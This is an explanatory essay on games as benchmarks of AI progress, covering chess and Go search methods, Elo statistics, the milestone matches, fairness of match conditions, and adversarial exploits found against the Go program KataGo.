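# Games as benchmarks of AI progress, and how people predicted when machines would beat the best human players

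## Why games became tests of machine intelligence

Games have served as tests of artificial intelligence (AI) for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Researchers write a program that plays chess, Go, poker or a video game, test it against people of known strength, and treat the result as a sign of progress in AI. In the most famous matches, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People have tried to predict the year of such wins for nearly as long as games have been used as tests. The matches took place in public and on known dates, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the results, which is hard to do with most predictions about AI.

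A game milestone is a stated result against human players, such as Deep Blue's win, that people use as a marker of AI progress. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) distinguishes milestones from benchmarks in the strict sense. It defines a benchmark as a set of test cases covering different abilities, and a milestone as one narrow problem under specified constraints. People usually use the terms more loosely, which matters little for the history of games because chess served both purposes. It offered a single match to win, and for decades before that match it was also used to measure how much programs improved each year.

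### Shannon's case for chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued for chess as a starting point in two articles in early 1950. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950), published in *Scientific American*, gave three reasons. Chess is a sharply defined problem, since the rules fix both the allowed moves and the goal, checkmate. It is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. And a machine could play a human opponent, which would give a clear measure of its ability "in this type of reasoning". Many people later took a chess match to measure more than the one type of reasoning Shannon had in mind.

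A month later, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) made the case for chess to a technical audience, this time without listing the human opponent as a reason. He again described chess as sharply defined and neither too easy nor too hard, and added that its discrete structure suits digital machines. He also argued that, because people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, a successful program would force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Forty years later, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who had built Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, repeated this dilemma almost unchanged in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*.

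Shannon cared about chess mainly because he hoped a solution would act as a "wedge" for problems of greater significance, including routing telephone calls, translating languages, making military decisions and orchestrating a melody. So the case for games has contained two claims from the start, and a program can support one without supporting the other. The first is that a game measures a machine's ability, and the second is that the methods that win the game will carry over to useful work.

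### Cheap trials, public ratings and famous opponents

Shannon's reasons for studying games were theoretical, but researchers also kept using games for decades for practical reasons. The most obvious is that games allow many trials in little time. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, described his plan to build robots that learn from their mistakes. Each robot would have needed thousands of attempts at a task, at perhaps a few minutes each, and the robots usually broke down along the way. A computer can simulate a board game at millions of moves per second, and many video games can run far faster than their normal speed. The conditions also stay the same from one trial to the next. Many researchers call games the "Formula 1" of AI for that reason, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

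Chess was also convenient because its players had public ratings. Chess federations give every tournament player an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score. A program could enter an ordinary tournament and get a rating on the same scale as human players. MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did so in 1967 and earned a rating of about 1500, roughly that of an average tournament player. By the summer of 1990, the U.S. Chess Federation rated Deep Thought at 2552, in the lower half of the range for grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. Such a rating scale is probably the most useful property a game can have for forecasters, because they can extend the trend as ratings rise over the years.

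Games also attracted publicity. According to a ChessBase article by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the draughts program Chinook, six programs met in a New York hotel in 1970 to play the first tournament for chess computers. Several hundred spectators came each evening, and the *New York Times* ran a headline about a "King-Size Blunder". The organisers repeated the event every year until 1994, and the programmers traded ideas between rounds. Companies were interested too. When IBM showed its shareholders a draughts program by its engineer Arthur Samuel, the company's president predicted that the share price would rise by fifteen points, and it did. A match against a famous champion promised far more attention, and people who knew nothing about computers could understand it.

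### The parts of a game-playing program

Most game-playing programs have the same few parts, and Shannon described nearly all of them. The program first needs the rules. Shannon stored a chess position as 64 numbers, one per square, with positive numbers for White's pieces and negative ones for Black's. Six routines, one for each kind of piece, worked out the possible moves, and another combined these into a list of all legal moves. The average length of that list is the game's branching factor. Estimates for chess run from Shannon's 30 to the 38 that Hsu and colleagues used, and the usual round figure is 35. For Go it is about 250.

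Shannon showed that a computer cannot play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, because there are too many lines. With about 30 legal moves in each position, one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

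The program therefore has to stop early and estimate who stands better. The rule that makes the estimate is the evaluation function, which gives a position a score without playing the game out. Shannon gave an illustration, which comes to this when Δ stands for White's count minus Black's:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for three kinds of badly placed pawn, and M for the number of legal moves. By this rule a rook is worth two pawns more than a bishop, and ten extra legal moves are worth as much as a pawn. The king's 200 points outweigh everything else together, so the program never puts material ahead of checkmate. Shannon called the smaller weights his own rough estimates.

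To look ahead, the program lists the possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. If White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, the program scores all nine resulting positions and assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, the worst outcomes of the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees +1. This procedure, called minimax, works at any depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

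Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions to search. The main remedy is alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. In Shannon's example, once the program has a move worth +1 and finds a reply that makes another move worth −7, it can drop the second move without looking at the remaining replies. According to Hsu and colleagues, alpha-beta search multiplies the number of positions by 6 per ply instead of 38. Over eight plies, that is about 1.7 million positions instead of 4 trillion. At Deep Thought's speed of 750,000 positions a second, the search would take two seconds instead of two months. Programmers in the 1970s found that each additional ply raised a program's rating by about 200 points.

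Stopping at a fixed depth can also make the program misjudge a position. If it stops just after White has captured a queen and just before Black captures one back, it counts White as nine points ahead. Shannon proposed avoiding this by evaluating only quiet positions. Later programs follow sequences of captures until none remain.

The remaining part is learning, by which the program sets its own weights. Samuel's draughts program improved by playing against itself, a method now called self-play. The Deep Thought team tuned about 120 weights so that the machine's preferred moves matched the masters' moves in 900 games between masters as often as possible. They judged the result no worse than the hand-made evaluation functions of other academic programs, but behind the best commercial ones. In newer systems, a neural network, a large adjustable formula that a computer fits to examples, evaluates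 positions and suggests which moves to examine. AlphaGo combined such networks with look-ahead.

### Visible and hidden positions

All of this assumes that the program has complete information about the position. In chess, draughts and Go it does, because both players see the whole board. These games also involve no luck, so, as Shannon pointed out, every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw with correct play, even though nobody has a practical way to find out which. That result depends only on the position, not on how the players reached it or what they believe about each other.

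Hidden information changes that. It is anything about the state of the game that one player knows and another does not, such as the cards in a hand. Shannon's example was Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains why choosing a move is harder in such games. The value of a bet in poker depends on what the opponent infers from it, and that inference depends on what the bettor would have done with other cards. If a player bets only on strong hands, opponents can tell that a bet means a strong hand, and if the player bluffs constantly, they soon stop folding. Good play therefore mixes bets on strong hands with bluffs, in proportions that are hard to work out.

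The amount of hidden information also matters. A player of Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker, holds one of 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to track them all. In Stratego, a board wargame, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights.

Chess gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Fog of War chess, a modern relative of Kriegspiel, uses the same pieces and board as ordinary chess, but players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program called Obscuro beat the game's top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. The player's ranking dates from August 2024, about 27 years after Deep Blue's win at ordinary chess. Some of that delay may be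 because far fewer people worked on the variant.

### The main milestones

The table lists the results that come up most often in arguments about AI progress.

| Year | Game | System | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Draughts (checkers) | Chinook | Marion Tinsley | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew ill |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
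| 2017 | Go | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| 2017 | Heads-up (two-player) poker | Libratus | Four professionals | Ahead after 120,000 hands |
| 2019 | Six-player poker | Pluribus | Five professionals at a time | Ahead after 10,000 hands |
| 2019 | StarCraft II (video game) | AlphaStar | Players in the European league | Reached Grandmaster, the top league |
| 2025 (published 2026) | Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |

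These results vary in strength. Chinook took the 1994 title without winning a game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, which relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there, concludes only that the program was close to the best player's level. Volz and Naujoks note that AlphaStar won show matches against professionals before it climbed the league. A place in the top league is still a weaker result than beating the world champion.

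The Go entries are better supported. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) confirms that Lee played AlphaGo on even terms, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, confirms the same of Ke Jie. Ten years after Lee's defeat, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game series against the program KataGo, but he had a two-stone handicap, which gave him extra moves at the start.

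Stratego has two dates because the match took place more than a year before the journal article appeared. Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played Ataraxos in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). Sokota and colleagues call it the first superhuman result in Stratego. In this field, "superhuman" means that a program's expected score against the best human players is more than half the points under stated conditions.

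### Too early on chess, too late on Go

Informed people misjudged the two most famous dates in the table, in opposite directions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. For Go, most people who predicted a date chose one later than 2016. Togelius's chapter says the best Go software was no match for good human players, then reports in the next sentence that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion between his first and second revisions.

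This is puzzling because both games left a measurable record of progress. The best chess programs were rated roughly 1400 in 1970, by Schaeffer's account. Hsu and colleagues report that they passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and that Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990, so the average gain was nearly 60 points a year. Later chess forecasters could have extrapolated from this record, but Simon had none, because programmers could not get a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958. Go forecasters had a record too, since programs had been rising through the amateur grades for years before AlphaGo, but most people who followed that progress still expected the champions to hold out longer than they did.

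## How playing strength is measured and when a machine counts as better than people

Most records of progress in chess and Go are lists of ratings, and most milestones are the results of short matches. Both are easy to overinterpret, because a rating predicts results against a particular group of players, and a match of five or six games is a small sample.

### The Elo formula

The U.S. Chess Federation uses this Elo formula to turn a player's rating lead, d, into an expected share of the points, with a win counting as one and a draw as half:

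expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 2700 can therefore only be interpreted relative to the ratings of other players on the same list.

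Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes how chess federations update ratings. They subtract a player's total expected score over a set of games from the player's actual score, multiply the difference by a factor called K, and add the result to the old rating. With K at 20, a player who scores 3½ points where the formula predicted 2½ gains 20 rating points. The world chess federation, FIDE, makes K four times as large for young players and beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400, so newcomers' ratings change quickly.

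A player's performance rating is the rating at which their expected score would equal their actual score. Someone who scores 76% against opponents rated 2600 has performed at about 2800. If a player wins every game, no finite rating fits the result, so federations have to adjust the formula.

Regan considers the rating system reliable enough for projections, although players with a 200-point lead score slightly less than the predicted 75% because the ratings are uncertain. On the FIDE scale, a player rated 2200 is informally considered a master, and the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Only eleven players had reached 2800 by about 2017.

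### Rating programs that rarely play people

A program can get a human rating only by playing rated humans, and strong programs have seldom done so. Regan counted at most a few hundred notable human-computer games under standard tournament conditions over forty years, with no more than a dozen for any major version of a program. The U.S. chess federation calls a rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer.

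Chess engine rating lists are based on games between programs, which can play each other thousands of times. These games measure the differences between engines precisely, but they do not connect engine ratings to human ratings. The top engine on one list was rated 3230 in 2017, and Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014. The 348-point difference is weak evidence of the gap in strength because the two ratings come from different pools of players.

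Researchers sometimes connect the rating pools for people and programs through a chain of comparisons. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to place KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, on the scale that goratings.org uses for professional players. The best human was then rated 3845. They started with an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had beaten four leading professionals by 20 games to 0. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, which put it at 4245 or more. They then used games between programs to link ELF OpenGo to KataGo, which they estimated at about 4500 when it used a modest amount of look-ahead, more than 600 points above the best human.

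Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their starting point is weak. At the usual 95% confidence level, a 20–0 record shows only that the winner's expected score is above 83%, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 points instead of 400. When they tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, three different starting points gave ratings of 3813, 3419 and 3174. The first would make the program nearly equal to the best human player, and the last would put it around 300th in the world.

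### Go stones and Atari scores

Go players have an older measure of strength, which is the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs for an even chance of winning. Among amateurs, one dan grade is about one stone, so a 2-dan should have roughly even chances against a 5-dan with a three-stone handicap. Handicaps are especially useful for measuring machines. If one side would win every game without a handicap, all we can learn from the Elo formula is that the gap is large, but a handicap can make the games close enough to measure it.

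A stone has no fixed value in Elo points, however. The European Go Federation has its own rating scale, on which a dan grade covers about 100 points, and Wang and colleagues quote its formula for the chance that a player rated A beats one rated B:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − A)/(3300 − B))^7)

A player rated 2300 has a 66% chance of beating one rated 2200, which corresponds to a gap of about 115 Elo points. A player rated 2800 has a 78% chance of beating one rated 2700, a gap of about 220 Elo points. The same 100-point difference in rating is therefore worth nearly twice as many Elo points near the top, probably because strong players make better use of a head start.

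Atari video games need another measure, since most of them have no opponent to beat. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score:

100% × (program's score − random play) / (human's score − random play)

If random play earns 200 points, the human 4,200 and the program 8,200, the program scores 200%. This measure puts games with very different point systems on one scale, but the score depends on who the human was. The usual reference is a games tester with limited practice rather than a record holder, so a score above 100% does not mean that a program can beat the best people. Averages over many games can also mislead, because a score of several thousand per cent in one game can offset failures in many others.

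### What a short match can prove

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6 against Kasparov in 1997, or 58%. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that would predict this score:

d = 400 × log10(0.583 / 0.417) = +58

Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three. The standard deviation of these results is about 0.34 points per game. Dividing by the square root of six, the number of games, gives a standard error of 0.14 in the average score, so the 95% range for Deep Blue's expected score runs from 0.31 to 0.86. In Elo points, that is very roughly −140 to +310. The match is therefore compatible with Deep Blue being clearly weaker than Kasparov or far stronger. At the same scoring rate, it would have taken about 65 games for the range to exclude equal strength.

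Some later matches were longer. Obscuro played 20 games of Fog of War chess, and *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 256 games of an online strategy game against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever. The table applies the same arithmetic to five matches and gives exact binomial ranges for those without draws.

| Match | Program's score | Implied Elo lead | Approximate 95% range |
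|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, chess | 3½ of 6 | +58 | −140 to +310 |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, Go | 4 of 5 | +240 | −160 to +920 |
| Obscuro v top-ranked player, Fog of War chess | 16 of 20 | +240 | +45 to +485 |
| Ataraxos v Niemeijer, Stratego | 17 of 20 | +300 | +170 to +620 |
| Generals.io agent v Mithraaaa | 189 of 256 | +180 | +130 to +230 |

AlphaGo and Obscuro both scored 80%, but Obscuro's result is much stronger evidence of superiority because it came from 20 games rather than five. A program exactly as strong as its opponent would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 only about 0.6% of the time. Judging by the five games alone, Lee could have been AlphaGo's equal. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie a year later and ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record made it much less plausible that Go programs in general were only equal to their human opponents.

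The arithmetic also assumes that the games are independent, which is rarely true when a person can learn from one game to the next. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own match. They told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and look for weaknesses. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If the games had been independent, an equal player would have had a less than 0.00026 chance of doing as well as Ataraxos. This calculation ignores the four draws and uses the chance that a fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 16 tosses. Since only Niemeijer could adapt, the dependence between games probably worked against the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship, so its strength did not depend on one opponent's style.

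Elo leads from different games are hard to compare. Good Stratego involves bluffing and risk, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess, which keeps rating differences small. According to Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos's 85% score was unprecedented at the highest level of the game. A chess favourite could score 85% with a less unusual advantage in skill.

Regan rated both sides in Deep Blue's match against Kasparov by comparing each move with the choices of a later engine. Over 205 moves each, Deep Blue came out at 2850, give or take 190, and Kasparov at 2585, give or take 260. Kasparov's official rating peaked at 2851, which suggests that he played well below his best, although Regan warns that the method measures similarity to the judging engine and gives little credit for setting the opponent difficult problems. Soon after the match, Levy (1997) asked in *The Meta-Science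 of Prediction in Computer Chess* whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it belonged among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. That seems about right, since Deep Blue had beaten the champion in a match, but six games could not show that it was superhuman.

### Match conditions and fairness

More games would reduce the statistical doubt, but they would not settle whether the two sides were playing the same game. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue that no match between a human and a machine can be wholly fair. They call a contest unfair when circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side, and they list seven respects in which the sides can differ:

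- input: whether both receive the same information in the same form, such as pixels on a screen;
- output: whether both have the same actions, speed and precision;
- experience: how much each has played before;
- knowledge: what each can draw on that others compiled, such as a book of openings;
- compute: how much calculation each can do;
- psychology: whether fear and tiredness affect both;
- common sense: whether both know, for example, that dragons tend to be dangerous.

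The rules of human sports mainly regulate input and output, for example through weight classes or drug bans. Spectators treat the other five as part of a player's skill. They praise a human who calculates further ahead or stays calm, but may call a machine with the same advantages unfair.

Canaan and colleagues then ask what it would take to remove the differences. If the human were given more and more of the machine's aids, beginning with its opening book and spare boards for trying out moves, the human would eventually have the whole program, and one algorithm would be playing both sides. If the machine instead had to give up everything that looks like mere calculation, no machine could ever win fairly, because every program consists of calculation. Complete fairness would require a machine with a human body and a human life history.

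The argument is strong against the idea it mainly addresses, that winning a game shows human-level intelligence. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a program is superhuman under stated conditions. That claim can be true even when the match is unequal, provided the report gives the conditions and readers remember them. Volz and Naujoks reach a similar practical conclusion and ask researchers to report the exact problem, the complexity of the program and how they collected the results.

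In board games, disputes over match conditions are mostly about knowledge and stamina. IBM prepared Deep Blue's openings with Kasparov in mind, though none of that preparation came up in the match. Kasparov complained that he had not seen the machine's earlier games. Video games raise harder problems, because the interface can decide a game. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. That version could see the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from both players, whereas a human has to move a camera around. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to move the camera, and it lost a live game to MaNa, but one game cannot show how much the camera mattered. Critics objected even more to AlphaStar's control of many units at once. For the European league games later in 2019, DeepMind limited how many actions the program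 could take within a few seconds.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of programs for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the world champions, OG, at a reduced version of the game. OpenAI had dropped most of its simplifications before the main matches, but it still limited the heroes, the characters from which each side picks its team, to a small part of the full roster. Neither side needed to know how the excluded heroes interact. The programs also received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, while a human has to click on the units one by one. Their reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a human's, but observers still saw them interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people.

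A bridge contest in Paris in 2022 left out even more. The program NooK, made by the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions at playing out the cards, but the contest did not test bidding, the other half of bridge. In the bidding, partners use a limited set of calls to tell each other about their hidden hands, and many players consider it the hardest part of the game. The contest was fairer than most in one respect, because NooK and each champion played the same deals against the same computer opponents, so neither could benefit from better cards.

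### Average strength and worst-case strength

After beating OG, OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 programs for four days. According to Canaan and colleagues, the programs won 99.4% of their competitive games, but one human team beat them ten times in a row. That win rate is an average over everyone who played, so it is a poor measure of how the programs do against an opponent who finds a weakness and keeps using it.

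Wang and colleagues searched for such a weakness in KataGo. They trained a second program, an adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could test how KataGo's network would respond in any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal numbers and could only make legal moves. The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

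Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually put its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Researchers measure KataGo's look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above about 128 visits. Much more look-ahead reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

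The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but its 97% score against KataGo would put its Elo rating about 600 points above KataGo's. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A single rating per player cannot represent this cycle. Elo ratings predict results well for players who win by ordinary good play, but they can fail completely for a player who has prepared to exploit a particular opponent.

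People could copy the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo. He also beat it after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A human professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the same idea to beat several other leading Go programs, which suggests the flaw comes from something the programs share.

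KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning, but further training restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in patches. Each defended program faced a newly trained or further trained adversary.

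| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training against a known attack usually stopped that attack, and new attacks often took more computing to find or won less often. But small variations of the ring kept working, even though Tseng and colleagues say that humans easily learn to spot the danger and can explain it to novices. One adversary found a different flaw, in which the December 2023 version gave away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper look-ahead. Pelrine copied several of the new attacks by hand. One took more than 20 attempts, and another worked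 on the third try against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

The adversary that discovered the ring trained on about a million games against opponents that never learned from their losses. Nobody can play that many games against a human champion whose play never changes, so human champions may have weaknesses that nobody has had the chance to find. But a human who kept losing to the same trick would presumably notice, while KataGo does not learn during a match. Whether the KataGo of 2022 counts as superhuman depends on the conditions, since it was far stronger than any professional who played normally but would probably have lost a match to one who knew about the ring.

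### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

The best recent measure of the gap between people and machines in ordinary play is Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo, played in Seoul in July 2026 with two handicap stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, although his estimated winning chance had been above 99% at one point. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

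The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. According to 羊城晚报, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Twenty seconds was still enough for KataGo to weigh 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In the second game, Shin opened with a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

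Press reports valued the two stones at 17 to 18.5 points on the board. An evaluation of the kind KataGo makes put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start, but he lost one game in three. Such estimates are based on both sides continuing to play at the program's level, which even the best human cannot do. In the second game, KataGo recovered about 14 of the 18.5 points.

Two wins in three games are weak evidence that two stones is the right handicap, since a player with exactly even chances would do at least that well half the time. Other evidence suggests that Shin did better than he would on average. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. After the match he told reporters that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently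 with that handicap. The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought even six stones might be necessary. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional player, thought that humans would have struggled even with three stones if they had not spent ten years learning from programs. The gap is therefore probably at least two stones, but nobody has played enough games to show how much larger it is.

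Even two stones is a large gap at this level. By the European formula, a player two stones stronger than someone rated 2800 is ahead by about 620 Elo points. This is close to the lead of over 600 that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo by a different method, though the agreement may be partly luck, since 2800 is about the level of Europe's best professionals and Shin is much stronger. Against a lead of that size, the best human would score about three points in a hundred even games. Shin said before the match that beating the program on even terms was currently impossible. Pelrine had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, but he did it by exploiting a flaw, whereas Shin's match tested how well both sides play Go.

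## Why Go resisted the search that worked for chess

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, Go programs still played like amateurs. Most programmers built them like chess programs, with alpha-beta search and an evaluation function. But alpha-beta search works well only if each position has fairly few legal moves and the program can score positions quickly. Go has about seven times as many legal moves per position as chess, and nobody knew how to score a Go position quickly.

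### How much alpha-beta search can skip

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains alpha-beta search with a tree of four final positions. White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and higher scores are better for White. The replies to A score 3 and 6, and Black would choose the lower, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so White will prefer A whatever the last position scores, and the program skips that position. The name comes from two limits the program tracks. Alpha is the highest score White can already guarantee, here 3, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to.

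The savings grow quickly in larger trees. To show that the position is worth exactly 3, the program has to prove that White can get at least 3 and cannot get more. Proving "at least 3" requires one good White move and every Black reply to it, which means the positions scoring 3 and 6. Proving "no more than 3" requires every White move but only one good Black reply to each, which means the positions scoring 3 and 2. In each proof, only one player's moves multiply the number of positions by the branching factor, b. Over d plies, each proof therefore takes about b^(d/2) positions, while plain minimax takes b^d.

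In a tree with b moves per position and an even number of plies d, the two proofs together take 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions, because they share one. That is three of the four positions in Plaat's tree, and 1,999 of the million in a tree with ten moves per position and six plies. With ideal pruning, a program can search about twice as deep for the same work.

Ideal pruning requires the program to examine the best move first. If it tried B before A in the small tree, it would have to score all four positions. Lecture slides by Sturtevant (2013) give the number of positions searched as b^d for the worst order, b^(3d/4) for an average order and b^(d/2) for a perfect one. Chess programs get close to the perfect order by trying captures early and by using the results of a shallow search to sort the moves for the next, deeper one. According to Plaat, strong programs examine the best move first in more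 than 90% of positions. Deep Thought also came close to the ideal, since its factor of 6 per ply is about the square root of 38.

The table shows how many plies a program can search if it examines a billion positions per move.

| Order of moves | Chess (b = 35) | Go (b = 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst (nothing skipped) | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Average | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Perfect | 11.7 | 7.5 |

The bottom row comes from setting b^(d/2) equal to 10^9, which gives d = 18 / log10(b). The chess program searches 11 to 12 plies ahead and the Go program only 7 to 8. To search as deep as the chess program, the Go program would have to examine nearly 100,000 times as many positions. If computers doubled in speed every two years, closing that gap would take about 33 years. The real gap was probably wider, because captures are less common in Go and trying them first does little to improve move ordering.

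### Why the size of the game does not settle its difficulty

People often explained Go's difficulty by the size of its whole game tree, which they estimated by raising the branching factor to the power of the number of moves in a typical game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives 35^80 (about 10^123) for chess and 250^150 (about 10^360) for Go. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi, who said people believed Go was harder because it has many more moves.

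But these totals prove only that Go, like chess, is too large to search to the end. The estimates for Go also vary enormously. Plaat's averages of 200 legal moves and 250 plies give about 10^575, but the extra 215 zeros do not make the game any harder to play. Some games with huge trees are easy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and a short calculation finds a perfect move however large the heaps are.

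Go on a small board is a better test of how much the number of legal moves matters. A 9×9 board has 81 points, and the number of legal moves falls by about one per ply, so the average is perhaps 50, not far above the average for chess. Yet according to Plaat, programs reached master level on that board only after their developers had replaced alpha-beta search with a different method.

A program can also consider fewer moves if it can tell which ones are bad. Regan describes how later chess programs search unpromising moves less deeply, which brings the effective branching factor below 2. At that rate, a billion positions would be enough to search about 30 plies. Early Go programs tried something similar. GNU Go, for example, generated only a few sensible kinds of moves, such as corner moves and connections between stones. But the rules these programs used to pick sensible moves were unreliable,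 so they missed too many good ones. The large number of moves in Go was a much bigger problem because programs were so bad at judging them.

### No quick score for a Go position

In chess, even counting pawns alone gives a meaningful evaluation in many positions, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Deep Blue's evaluation function was far more elaborate, with 8,150 adjustable numbers, but it still started from the usual piece values. IBM's team set all of them by hand, with advice from several grandmasters, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017).

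Unlike in chess, counting the pieces in Go is almost no help in judging who is ahead, because all the stones are alike and both sides usually have about the same number. Players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of the board, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The result depends on which groups of stones will survive and which empty areas they will enclose, and a single stone on the far side of the board can change both.

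Programmers tried to evaluate Go positions directly, with routines that estimated each side's territory and checked which groups were safe. These routines were much slower than adding up the values of chess pieces, so the programs could examine fewer positions, and the estimates were still poor. Silver and colleagues report that researchers had come to believe that evaluating Go positions was intractable.

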